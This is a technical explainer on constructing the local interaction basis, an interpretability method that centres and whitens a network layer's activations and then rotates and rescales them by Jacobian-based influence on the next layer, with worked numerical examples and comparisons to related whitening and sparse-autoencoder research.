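# Constructing the Local Interaction Basis from Activations and Jacobians

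## What the local interaction basis is for and the mathematics it needs

The local interaction basis (LIB) is a set of coordinates for describing the activity inside a trained neural network. It comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a network runs by studying its weights and internal activity. The method computes the coordinates from how each layer's activity varies over a collection of inputs and how strongly each direction of that activity influences the next layer. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published it with outside collaborators in May 2024. They hoped the coordinates would line up with the network's features, which are the quantities it represents, such as whether a photograph shows an animal.

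### Activations, neurons and coordinates

A network processes its input layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the layer before by a table of weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes on a new list. For a given input, that new list is the layer's activation vector, $f$. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tests the method on a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The network has two hidden layers of 60 neurons each, so every photograph produces a vector of 60 numbers in each layer. The paper also tests the method on GPT2-small, a language model from 2019 whose main channel between layers, the residual stream, carries 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word).

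A network's activations are often hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* retells the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. By 2023, many of them had stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

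That judgement was common when LIB appeared, but later work has challenged it. Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main role, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found one dominant role for most neurons in a related model, though some were truly polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to extract features. These results weaken the case for new coordinates in the hidden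 units of a language model's fully connected (MLP) layers, where these studies looked. The case is different for the 768 numbers of the residual stream, since every earlier part of the network adds to them.

A neuron can also look muddled for a quite harmless reason. Take a layer with two neurons that keeps track of two features, brightness $b$ and "vehicle-ness" $v$, and suppose the neurons output $f_1 = b + v$ and $f_2 = b - v$. A photograph with $b = 3$ and $v = 2$ gives $f = (5, 1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, yet nothing is lost: half the sum of the outputs is $b$ and half the difference is $v$. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case, perpendicular feature directions that miss the neuron axes, among the ways a neuron can be polysemantic without any crowding of features. It is the case LIB bets on. In matrix form the repair is

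$$\begin{pmatrix} b \\ v \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} f_1 \\ f_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

### What the method delivers

LIB supplies one such matrix, $C$, for each layer. The new coordinates are $\hat f = C f$, and the network itself does not change.

First, the matrix should drop directions that do not matter, either because the activations never vary along them or because they do not affect the next layer. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method that Bushnaq and colleagues compare with LIB, identifies only the first kind. If $f_1 + f_2$ varies the most across inputs but the next layer uses only $f_1 - f_2$, PCA still ranks $f_1 + f_2$ first.

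Each remaining coordinate should also interact with few coordinates in the next layer, because a computation is much easier to follow when each quantity depends on two or three others rather than sixty. There is some theoretical reason to hope for this. For a single input, the chosen directions give the sparsest possible interactions, but Bushnaq and colleagues have no proof that this holds over a whole dataset.

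Finally, the coordinates should be ordered by importance, with each scaled by how much it influences the next layer. The results were mostly encouraging on small networks, but LIB helped very little on language models.

Two companion papers introduced the method. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) supplied the theory and proposed an "interaction basis" that measures influence on the network's final layer. That version is now called the global interaction basis (GIB). The experiments paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*, measured influence on the next layer instead, hence "local", because this gave similar results with less computation. Its code, *rib (LIB)*, still uses the method's older name, RIB. Breaking networks into interpretable components was also the long-term agenda of Anthropic's interpretability team,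 but Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has recently turned towards work with more immediate uses in safety.

### Weights that can change without effect

LIB is motivated by degeneracy, meaning that many different weights compute the same thing. This makes a network's weights a poor guide to what it computes. For example, an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, multiplies by two weight matrices in a row, and only their product affects the output. Similarly, 3 times 4 and 2 times 6 both give 12, so there is no point in asking why the first weight is 3. Training also produces less obvious cases. Suppose one neuron's output is always twice another's, $f_2 = 2f_1$, on all the data. A neuron in the next layer that computes $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$ then computes $(w_1 + 2w_2) f_1$. The weights $(5, 0)$ and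 $(1, 2)$ therefore give identical results, but someone reading them would conclude that the second neuron is unused in the first case and matters most in the second.

Every exact dependence of this kind frees one weight for each neuron in the next layer, or 60 weights between the hidden layers of the photograph network. In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues expect trained networks to have much of this freedom. Their argument draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models with redundant parameters, which predicts that learning favours degenerate solutions and that these generalise better to new data. They concede that the predictions apply directly only at the best possible solution, which real training seldom reaches.

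Bushnaq and colleagues describe three sources of degeneracy. First, activations can depend linearly on one another, as in the example just given. Second, the gradients that flow back to a layer can also be linearly dependent. For example, if later layers use only $f_1 + f_2$, any weights that alter only $f_1 - f_2$ can change without affecting the network's output. Third, neurons can switch on and off for exactly the same inputs. LIB deals with the first two sources but not the third. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider the list complete and call it a starting point.

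LIB's description of a network does not depend on the arbitrary choice of basis for each layer's activations. If one multiplies a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and adjusts the weights to compensate, the interaction basis stays the same up to sign flips. The exception is when two directions are exactly equal in importance, because any mixture of the two is then equally good.

### The mathematical tools

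Vectors are columns, so a matrix multiplies a vector from the left. The examples for the first few tools use one small dataset of four inputs. Their activation vectors are $(3, 3)$, $(-3, -3)$, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which have mean zero.

A Gram matrix holds the average, over the data, of the products of pairs of coordinates. For activations it is $G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x f(x) f(x)^T$, where $x$ runs over the $n$ inputs. In the example each diagonal entry is $(9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5$ and each off-diagonal entry is $(9 + 9 - 1 - 1)/4 = 4$, so

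$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the mean is zero, the diagonal entries are variances and the others show how far two neurons move together.

Eigendecomposition finds the directions that a symmetric matrix only stretches (the eigenvectors) and the stretching factors (the eigenvalues). Here $G$ turns $(1, 1)$ into $(9, 9)$ and leaves $(1, -1)$ as it is, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. One writes $G = U^T D U$, with the eigenvalues on the diagonal of $D$ and the eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, as the *rows* of $U$:

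$$U = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Many textbooks put eigenvectors in columns. With rows, $Uf$ directly gives the coordinates of $f$ along the eigenvectors.

PCA is that rotation, once the mean is zero. It sends $(3, 3)$ to about $(4.24, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ to about $(0, 1.41)$. The new coordinates are uncorrelated, and their variances are the eigenvalues, 9 and 1.

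Whitening then divides each new coordinate by the square root of its variance, here 3 and 1. The four points become $(\pm 1.41, 0)$ and $(0, \pm 1.41)$, with variance 1 in every direction, and their Gram matrix is the identity. LIB needs this because whitened data stay white under any further rotation. For example, rotating the four points by 45 degrees moves them to $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, where the coordinates are still uncorrelated and have variance 1. The method can therefore choose its final directions by influence alone, without reintroducing correlations.

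The pseudo-inverse, written with a superscript $+$, handles directions without variance, where whitening would divide by zero. For a diagonal matrix, it inverts the non-zero entries and leaves the zeros unchanged, so $\mathrm{diag}(3, 0)^+ = \mathrm{diag}(\tfrac13, 0)$. Multiplying by it sets any component along a direction without variance to zero.

The Jacobian, $J$, turns from the data to the network. It is the table of derivatives of every next-layer coordinate (one row each) with respect to every current-layer coordinate (one column each), at one input. Let the next layer compute $g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2)$ and $g_2 = f_1 + f_2$, where ReLU is the common non-linear function that replaces negative numbers by zero. At $f = (3, 1)$ and at $f = (1, 3)$ the Jacobians are

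$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They differ because the ReLU is off at the second input.

The average of $J^T J$ over the data is the Gram matrix of the Jacobian's rows, $M$. If those two inputs are all the data, and one skips whitening for the moment,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = V^T \Lambda V,$$

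with eigenvalues $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$. The rows of $V$ are again $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, scaled to length 1. An eigenvalue of $M$ is an interaction strength: the squared gradient along one direction, summed over the next layer's coordinates and averaged over the data. The rotation also thins out the interactions. In the old coordinates $g_1$ and $g_2$ both depended on both neurons. In the new ones $g_2$ depends only on the sum direction and $g_1$ only on the difference.

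Singular value decomposition (SVD) also finds these directions. It splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The directions that the matrix stretches are its right singular vectors, and the factors by which it stretches them are its singular values. Stacking the rows of the two Jacobians gives a matrix with rows $(1, -1)$, $(1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Its right singular vectors are the rows of $V$, and its singular values are 2 and about 1.41. Dividing their squares, 4 and 2, by the number of inputs gives the eigenvalues 2 and 1. In the experiments paper, Bushnaq and colleagues refer to an SVD of the Jacobians but compute it through $M$.

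| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f$ | activation vector of one layer for one input |
| $H$ | matrix that subtracts the mean activation |
| $G = U^T D U$ | Gram matrix of the centred activations $Hf$; $D$ holds the variances |
| $\tilde f = (D^{1/2})^+ U H f$ | whitened activations |
| $J$ | derivatives of the next layer's $\hat f$ with respect to this layer's $\tilde f$ |
| $M = V^T \Lambda V$ | Gram matrix of the rows of $J$; $\Lambda$ holds the interaction strengths |
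| $\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2} V \tilde f$ | activations in LIB coordinates |

Put together, and read from right to left in the order of the operations, the matrix is

$$C = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^+\, U\, H.$$

In one place, the experiments paper prints the two leftmost factors in the opposite order. The rotation has to come before the scaling, because the entries of $\Lambda$ belong to the rotated directions. The paper's pseudocode treats activations as rows, so everything there is transposed.

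### What the construction takes for granted

Using $J$ assumes linearisation, meaning that the gradient at a data point approximates the effect of a finite change. This assumption fails in the ReLU example, where the gradient of $g_1$ at $(1, 3)$ is zero but raising $f_1$ from 1 to 4 switches the neuron on.

Relying on $G$ and $M$ assumes that two tables of averages, one of activations and one of gradients, are enough to identify the right directions. The theory paper derives both tables by approximating the second derivatives of the network's error, treating activations and gradients as independent.

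LIB also depends on the layer having no more features than dimensions, because $C$ can return at most as many coordinates as the layer has dimensions. Under the rival view, superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, each feature is active on few inputs, and describing them takes an overcomplete set of directions, meaning more directions than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues knew that methods built on superposition were already producing interpretable features, but they assumed no more features than dimensions because that was less complex. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, its web summary of the two papers, Apollo Research gave the further reason that it wanted a bet whose success did not depend on everyone else's.

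## First step: centring, discarding and whitening the activations

The first half of the construction needs only a record of a layer's activations over the data, and no gradients. It subtracts the mean, rotates to the principal components, drops the components that never vary and rescales the others to variance 1:

$$\tilde f = (D^{1/2})^+\, U H f.$$

Most of this step is standard whitening. How well it works for LIB depends on the variance threshold below which the method drops a direction, and on how much to trust the directions just above that threshold.

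### Folding the biases into the weights

A layer normally computes $\mathrm{act}(Wf + b)$, where act is the non-linear function and the bias $b$ is a list of constants that the layer adds whatever the input. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite this so that the bias disappears as a separate object. They put an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, at the front of every activation vector, and they move the bias into a new first column of the weights:

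$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ f_{\text{orig}} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ b & W_{\text{orig}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying these gives a 1 followed by $W_{\text{orig}} f_{\text{orig}} + b$, which is what the layer computed before. The 1 passes through a ReLU unchanged, so the next layer receives it too. GPT2-small uses GELU, a smoother function that would turn the 1 into about 0.84, so in that model the constant has to bypass the function. A layer of 60 neurons now has 61 coordinates, and the network's outputs are unchanged.

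The instructions for *rib (LIB)* put the folding before any computation of the basis, partly because of a later step. LIB measures the connections between finished coordinates with integrated gradients, which follow a path that starts at zero activation, and the bookkeeping is simpler if zero input gives zero output.

The folding also turns centring into a matrix multiplication. No matrix can send $f$ to $f - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean, because every matrix sends the zero vector to itself. Once there is a coordinate that always equals 1, a matrix can subtract $\mu$ by subtracting $\mu$ times that coordinate. Take the four points from the previous section and shift them by $(10, 4)$, so that they are all positive, as ReLU outputs would be: $(13, 7)$, $(7, 1)$, $(11, 3)$ and $(9, 5)$. Then

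$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -10 & 1 & 0 \\ -4 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 13 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The experiments paper writes this as $H_{jj'} = \delta_{jj'} - \mathbb{E}(f_j)\,\delta_{0j'}$, where $\delta$ is 1 if its two indices agree and 0 otherwise. Read literally, the formula also subtracts the constant's mean from the constant, which makes it 0. The paper elsewhere keeps the constant direction separate and unchanged, so the subtraction must be meant to apply only to the rows below the first.

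Centring loses no information, because $H$ has an inverse that adds the mean back, and the next layer's weights can absorb that inverse. For example, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2 - 2)$ from the raw activations computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_1 - c_2 + 4)$ from the centred activations $c$, so only its bias changes.

### The Gram matrix, with and without centring

For the four shifted points, the Gram matrix of the centred activations is

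$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros beside the corner come from the centring, because 1 times a coordinate with mean zero averages to zero. The eigenvalues are 9, 1 and 1. Because two of them are equal, any mixture of the constant and the difference direction $(1, -1)$ is also an eigenvector, so a numerical routine could return a "feature" that is partly the constant. The pseudocode for LIB prevents this by decomposing only the block without the constant and putting a 1 in the corner of $U$. The other two coordinates then go through the same rotation and rescaling as in the previous section.

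The theory paper defines $G$ without centring. On the same four points, and leaving the constant coordinate out, that gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 105 & 44 \\ 44 & 21 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose leading eigenvector lies within 1.5 degrees of the mean, $(10, 4)$. The activations vary most along $(1, 1)$, but the leading direction mostly records where the cloud of points sits.

Whether the activations are centred matters less than it seems to, because the theory paper also adds a constant coordinate to every activation vector. If the Gram matrix includes that coordinate, the centred and uncentred versions differ only by multiplication with the invertible $H$ on one side and its transpose on the other. They therefore have the same number of zero eigenvalues, so both versions drop the same number of directions. In practice, centring helps by keeping the constant in its own coordinate, separate from the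 features.

### Why the rescaling comes before the next rotation

In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues look for coordinates in which both $G$ and $M$, the Gram matrix of the Jacobian's rows, are diagonal. The coordinates would then be uncorrelated over the data, and each would have a separate influence. In general, no single rotation makes both matrices diagonal. Suppose the next layer responds twice as strongly to $f_1$ as to $f_2$, so that $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ in the neuron coordinates. $G$ becomes diagonal only after a 45-degree rotation, after which $M$ is no longer diagonal.

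Whitening removes the conflict because it turns $G$ into the identity matrix $I$, and $V I V^T = I$ for every rotation $V$. The second step can then rotate the axes to suit $M$. Without the rescaling, a 45-degree rotation of $\mathrm{diag}(9, 1)$ would restore the matrix with 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it, which is a correlation of 0.8.

One could also whiten the gradients first and then rotate to decorrelate the activations. When both matrices have full rank and no two directions have the same singular value, this gives the same coordinates up to sign. Starting with the activations is more convenient because collecting them takes much less compute than collecting Jacobians.

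*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that infinitely many matrices whiten the same data. For data without dead directions, they all differ by a rotation (or a reflection), and PCA whitening is one of them. The axes of $\tilde f$ are therefore only a starting point, and the second step chooses the candidate features. This is also why a layer's original coordinates don't matter to LIB. Whitening reduces any invertible change of coordinates to a rotation, $M$ rotates with it, and the second step finds the same directions.

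Standardising, which takes less computation than whitening, divides each neuron by its own standard deviation. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that this leaves the correlations between neurons in place and depends on the starting coordinates. In the example, it divides both neurons by $\sqrt 5$, and their correlation is still 0.8. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) standardised the 256 activations of a network that reconstructs neutrino directions, and found that one stable axis dominated the network's sensitivity, averaged over events. Standardising is reasonable for the sparse autoencoders they trained, but in LIB it would let the second rotation bring correlations back.

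### When a direction counts as unused

If the example had a third neuron that always output $f_1 + f_2$, then $f_1 + f_2 - f_3$ would be zero on every input, and $G$ would have a zero eigenvalue along $(1, 1, -1)$. The pseudo-inverse would set that coordinate to zero, so the method could drop it.

This could be a mistake on new data. An input that produced $(13, 7, 25)$ would break the pattern by 5, and the new coordinates would not show it. The theory paper gives a partial answer. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weights attached to a direction that never varies do nothing useful on the training data, so the penalty pushes them towards zero, and the 5 would have little effect on the trained network. This is a tendency, and it applies only to directions that do not vary in the *training* data. If the sample for LIB is narrower than the training data, a direction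 may not vary in the sample even though the network uses it.

Eigenvalues computed from real activations are never exactly zero, so discarding directions requires a cutoff. The LIB code's default is $10^{-15}$. The pseudocode applies it to the eigenvalues, which are variances, so it discards only directions with a standard deviation below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. The cutoff also does not adjust to the layer's scale. In 64-bit arithmetic, eigenvalue routines make errors of roughly $10^{-16}$ times the largest eigenvalue. In a layer whose largest variance is 100, a direction with zero variance can therefore have a computed eigenvalue of $10^{-14}$ and be kept.

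The theory paper suggests a much higher cutoff, although it does not present it as one for the code. The argument assumes that we can ignore a mean squared change of $\epsilon$ in the network's output. If a direction has standard deviation $\sigma$, changing a weight attached to it by $\delta$ changes the next layer's input by about $\delta\sigma$ and the squared error by about $(\delta\sigma)^2$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, a weight can change by 1 without exceeding this tolerance. Directions with standard deviation below $\sqrt\epsilon$, or variance below $10^{-4}$ in this example, can therefore be treated as dead. By this reasoning, the default cutoff corresponds to a tolerance of $10^{-15}$, far smaller than any difference a user would notice. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of $\epsilon$ an open problem and suggest fitting it to the question being studied, for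 example by using the variation between networks trained from different random starts.

A higher cutoff, however, can discard important directions, because it is applied before the method measures how much each direction influences the next layer. Suppose one direction has standard deviation 0.01 and feeds the next layer through a weight of 500, while another has standard deviation 3 and a weight of 1. The first moves the next neuron by about 5 and the second by about 3, yet a cutoff of $10^{-3}$ on the variance would delete the first. The tiny default cutoff keeps it for the second step, which can rank it properly. That seems the better trade for LIB, since keeping the extra directions has little downside beyond more computation.

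The sample matters as well as the cutoff, because a direction is only "unused" on a particular set of inputs. For GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the principal components from 50,000 sequences of web text, about 51 million tokens. For TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, they used 99% of its dataset of children's stories. For their third transformer, which adds two numbers modulo 113, they used the 30% of all possible sums on which it had trained. The web text covers a much smaller share of what GPT2-small can process, and a direction that matters only for Finnish, for example, would have hardly any variance in a mostly English sample.

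### How whitening magnifies noise

Whitening rescales every direction that remains after discarding to the same standard deviation. If one direction has standard deviation 3 and another contains only jitter with standard deviation 0.01, the first is 300 times larger before whitening. Afterwards they are the same size, because whitening divides the first by 3 and the jitter by 0.01.

One sign of this is a long tail of coordinates in $\tilde f$ that have unit variance but no visible pattern. A sharper test is to fit the whitening on half of the data and measure the variances on the other half. With a small sample, the directions with the smallest estimated variance tend to have variances above 1 on the other half, because their estimates were low partly by chance.

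The number of data points per dimension controls this effect. The Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory gives the spread of the estimated variances when the true variances are all 1 and the data points are independent. The estimates range from about 0.54 to 1.60 with 32,768 points in 2,304 dimensions, but stay within 1% of the true value with 51 million points in 768 dimensions. Neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but even if each of the 50,000 sequences counted as a single point, the range would be about 0.77 to 1.26. Sampling error in $G$ is thus unlikely to explain LIB's weak results on GPT2-small.

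Whitening can do harm in other settings. *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime* (2025) shows that when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of data points, the estimated variances and directions are both inaccurate, and it gives a correction for each. Holstege and colleagues observed the consequence in linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a network's activations. As the number of noise coordinates approached the number of samples, plain whitening inflated some of the noise so much that the classifier began to rely on it.

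Unlike a probe, LIB undoes whitening's magnification of noise in its second step. When whitening multiplies a coordinate by 100, it divides the gradient with respect to that coordinate by 100, because a unit step in the new coordinate is a step of 1/100 in the old one. The second step scales each coordinate by its gradient, so the noise ends up at its original size times the direction's influence. An error in the estimated variance also cancels, provided the direction does not mix with others. To the extent that gradients measure influence correctly, the magnified noise is therefore mostly a problem for people who use $\tilde f$ directly.

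The usual remedy is regularisation, which divides by $\sqrt{\lambda + \varepsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance and $\varepsilon$ a small constant. This is a problem for LIB because the result is no longer white, so the second step can reintroduce correlations. For example, with variances 9 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the rescaled variances are 0.9 and 0.5, and a 45-degree rotation then produces an off-diagonal covariance of 0.2.

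In language models, adding $\varepsilon$ can leave the activations far from white. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, and 97% in GPT-2. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is only $10^{-4}$ of the largest variance. If GPT-2's other 3% were spread evenly over the remaining 767 directions, each would have a variance of about $0.4 \times 10^{-4}$ of the largest. Whitening would leave that variance at 0.29 instead of 1, so a constant meant to control a few noisy directions would distort nearly all of them. Holstege and colleagues use a more careful method, which keeps the eigenvectors and corrects each variance separately, but it doesn't make the sample exactly white either.

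### Whitening before feature extraction since 2025

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, later tested whether PCA whitening helps sparse autoencoders find interpretable features. They trained autoencoders with and without whitening on a middle layer of each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single feature, whitening raised its accuracy from 0.757 to 0.812 for autoencoders with a soft sparsity penalty, and from 0.754 to 0.809 for those that keep a fixed number of features active. On a test of removing spurious correlations, the score rose from 0.176 to 0.271 with the soft penalty but did not change significantly with a fixed number of active features. Reconstruction got worse for both kinds, with explained variance falling by about 0.04. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that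 whitening makes the autoencoder use capacity on directions that are only noise. They fitted the whitening for Gemma-2-2B on 32,768 activation vectors, the first of the two cases calculated above, so some of that noise may come from their estimate of the variances.

Others have adopted the step without testing it separately. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) describes the same operations but rotates before removing the mean, and estimates the principal components from only the first few batches of data.

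Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction, the first principal component, before training and add it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in a separate training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Whitening, by contrast, keeps that direction and gives it the same weight as any other.

These results support the idea behind LIB's first step, that variance is a poor guide to which directions matter. They are weaker evidence for LIB itself, because a sparse autoencoder works directly on the whitened activations, without LIB's second step, which shrinks the noise again, and can extract more features than the layer has dimensions.

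### What the first step leaves in place

This step cannot remove a direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the next layer. The sum $f_1 + f_2$, with its variance of 9, would survive even if the next layer used only the difference, and whitening would give the sum and the difference equal variance. In all five of their modular-addition networks, Bushnaq and colleagues found principal components of this kind just before the last linear map, where one could run PCA after the map instead. They also found some in the residual stream between attention and the MLP layer, apparently information left over from earlier that the later layers don't use, and they see no simple fix for these within PCA. The second step, which uses gradients, is meant to remove such directions.

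The network's final layer has no next layer to measure influence on, so LIB only centres and rotates its activations, without rescaling them, which gives $C = UH$. The rotation makes the final coordinates uncorrelated and otherwise changes nothing, because $M$ for the layer before sums squared gradients over all output coordinates, and rotating the outputs doesn't change that sum. Rescaling would change it. For example, if one output direction has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, whitening them would raise the second one's share of the squared influence by a factor of 10,000 relative to the first. LIB computes earlier layers' coordinates backwards from the output, so the ranking of those coordinates would then depend mostly on the smallest variations in the output.

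## Second step: rotating and rescaling by influence on the next layer

After whitening, every remaining direction has variance 1, including directions that have no effect on the next layer. The second step measures how strongly the next layer responds to each direction, rotates the axes to match those responses, and rescales each axis in proportion. PCA and whitening are standard tools, and Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* presents this second step as "the key new ingredient".

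### Collecting the gradients

If $l$ numbers the layers, the Jacobian for one input $x$ is

$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{\partial \hat f^{\,l+1}_i}{\partial \tilde f^{\,l}_j}.$$

Each column corresponds to a whitened direction of the current layer, and each row to a finished LIB coordinate of the next layer. The method therefore has to compute the next layer's basis before this one, working backwards from the output.

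Between the two hidden layers of the photograph network, $J$ has up to 60 rows and 60 columns for each photograph. Stacking the Jacobians for 50,000 training photographs gives a matrix of up to 3 million rows and 60 columns. In the experiments paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the second step as an SVD of this stack, which amounts to a PCA of its rows without subtracting the mean row. Subtracting the mean would remove some of the influence on the next layer that this step is meant to measure. For example, if the next layer had a single coordinate that depended linearly on this layer, its gradient would be the same on every input, and subtracting the mean would leave only zeros.

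Nobody has to store the stack. All the method needs is the Gram matrix of its rows,

$$M_{jj'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \sum_i J_{ij}(x)\, J_{ij'}(x),$$

which has only 60 rows and 60 columns. A program can add each photograph's contribution to $M$ and then discard the Jacobian.

The pseudocode takes the gradients with respect to the raw activations, which is what automatic differentiation supplies, and converts the finished table afterwards. With the constant coordinate left out, and in column notation, the conversion is

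$$M = D^{1/2}\, U\, M_{\text{raw}}\, U^T D^{1/2}.$$

The mean does not appear, because shifting the activations by a fixed amount leaves the gradients alone. Take the two neurons with the Gram matrix that has 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it, and let the next layer compute $2f_1$ and $f_2$, so that $M_{\text{raw}} = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 22.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

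The first whitened direction is the sum direction, along which the activations had variance 9. After whitening, a unit step along it is three times as long in the raw activations as a unit step along the difference direction, which is why the entry in the corner is large.

### Rotating, discarding and rescaling

In the eigendecomposition $M = V^T \Lambda V$, the rows of $V$ are the new axes and the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are their interaction strengths. In the example, the strengths are 23.47 and 1.53. The first row of $V$ is about $(0.98, 0.21)$, so the new axes are rotated about 12 degrees from the principal components.

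An interaction strength is an average of squares, so it is zero only if the direction has no gradient to any next-layer coordinate on any input. LIB drops such directions. In the example where $f_1 + f_2$ varies a lot but the next layer uses only $f_1 - f_2$, whitening had to keep the sum. There $M = \mathrm{diag}(0, 2)$, so LIB drops the sum. The remaining whitened coordinate is $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt 2$, and multiplying it by $\sqrt 2$ gives back $f_1 - f_2$.

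In practice, the zero eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ are only approximately zero, so the pseudocode removes tiny ones with the same routine it uses for $D$. A fixed cutoff is riskier here because the scale of $\Lambda$ depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying all outputs by 1,000 would multiply every eigenvalue by a million, which could push one that should be zero over the threshold.

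Finally, LIB multiplies each surviving coordinate by the square root of its interaction strength, which completes the formula:

$$\hat f = \Lambda^{1/2} V \tilde f, \qquad C = \Lambda^{1/2}\, V\, (D^{1/2})^+\, U\, H.$$

The rescaling changes each rotated coordinate's variance from 1 to $\lambda$ and its average squared gradient from $\lambda$ to 1. The product of the two stays the same, but the variance alone now measures how much the coordinate matters to the next layer. LIB coordinates that hardly matter can therefore be identified by their low variance, without computing another gradient.

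A diagonal $M$ does not guarantee sparse interactions, because it only requires the columns of the stacked Jacobian to be perpendicular, and perpendicular columns can have no zero entries. Suppose one direction changes two next-layer coordinates by 2 and 2, and another changes them by 1 and $-1$, on every input. Then $M = \mathrm{diag}(8, 2)$, so the second step makes no further rotation, yet all four possible connections are present. When all layers are linear, the next layer's basis rotates to remove this pattern, and each coordinate connects to only one coordinate in the next layer. With non-linear layers, LIB relies on the next layer's basis fitting well enough to make the interactions sparse.

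### Working backwards from the output

The recursion starts at the final layer with $C = UH$, the centred and rotated outputs. It then computes the previous layer's coordinates using Jacobians towards those outputs, and continues back to the input. Each Jacobian reaches only one layer ahead, and influence on later layers enters through the scaling of the next layer's coordinates.

One can see this by splitting the Jacobian. Let $K(x)$ hold the derivatives of the next layer's *whitened* coordinates with respect to the current whitened coordinates. The LIB coordinates of the next layer are $\Lambda^{1/2} V$ times its whitened ones, so $J = \Lambda^{1/2} V K$, with $\Lambda$ and $V$ from the next layer. Multiplying out $J^T J$ gives

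$$M^{l} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x K(x)^T\, M^{l+1}\, K(x).$$

So each layer's table of influence is the next layer's table carried back through one layer of gradients. The next layer's rotation makes its coordinates easier to read but doesn't separately affect earlier layers, because only the combination $V^T \Lambda V$ enters their tables.

Without the rescaling, $M^{l+1}$ would drop out of the formula and every next-layer direction would count equally. Suppose the next layer has two whitened directions, $a$ with interaction strength 100 and $b$ with interaction strength 0.01. In the current layer, direction $p$ affects $a$ with gradient 1, and direction $q$ affects $b$ with gradient 3. LIB gives $p$ a strength of $1^2 \times 100 = 100$ and $q$ a strength of $3^2 \times 0.01 = 0.09$. Without the rescaling, their strengths would be 1 and 9, so $q$ would rank first even though almost nothing downstream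 depends on it.

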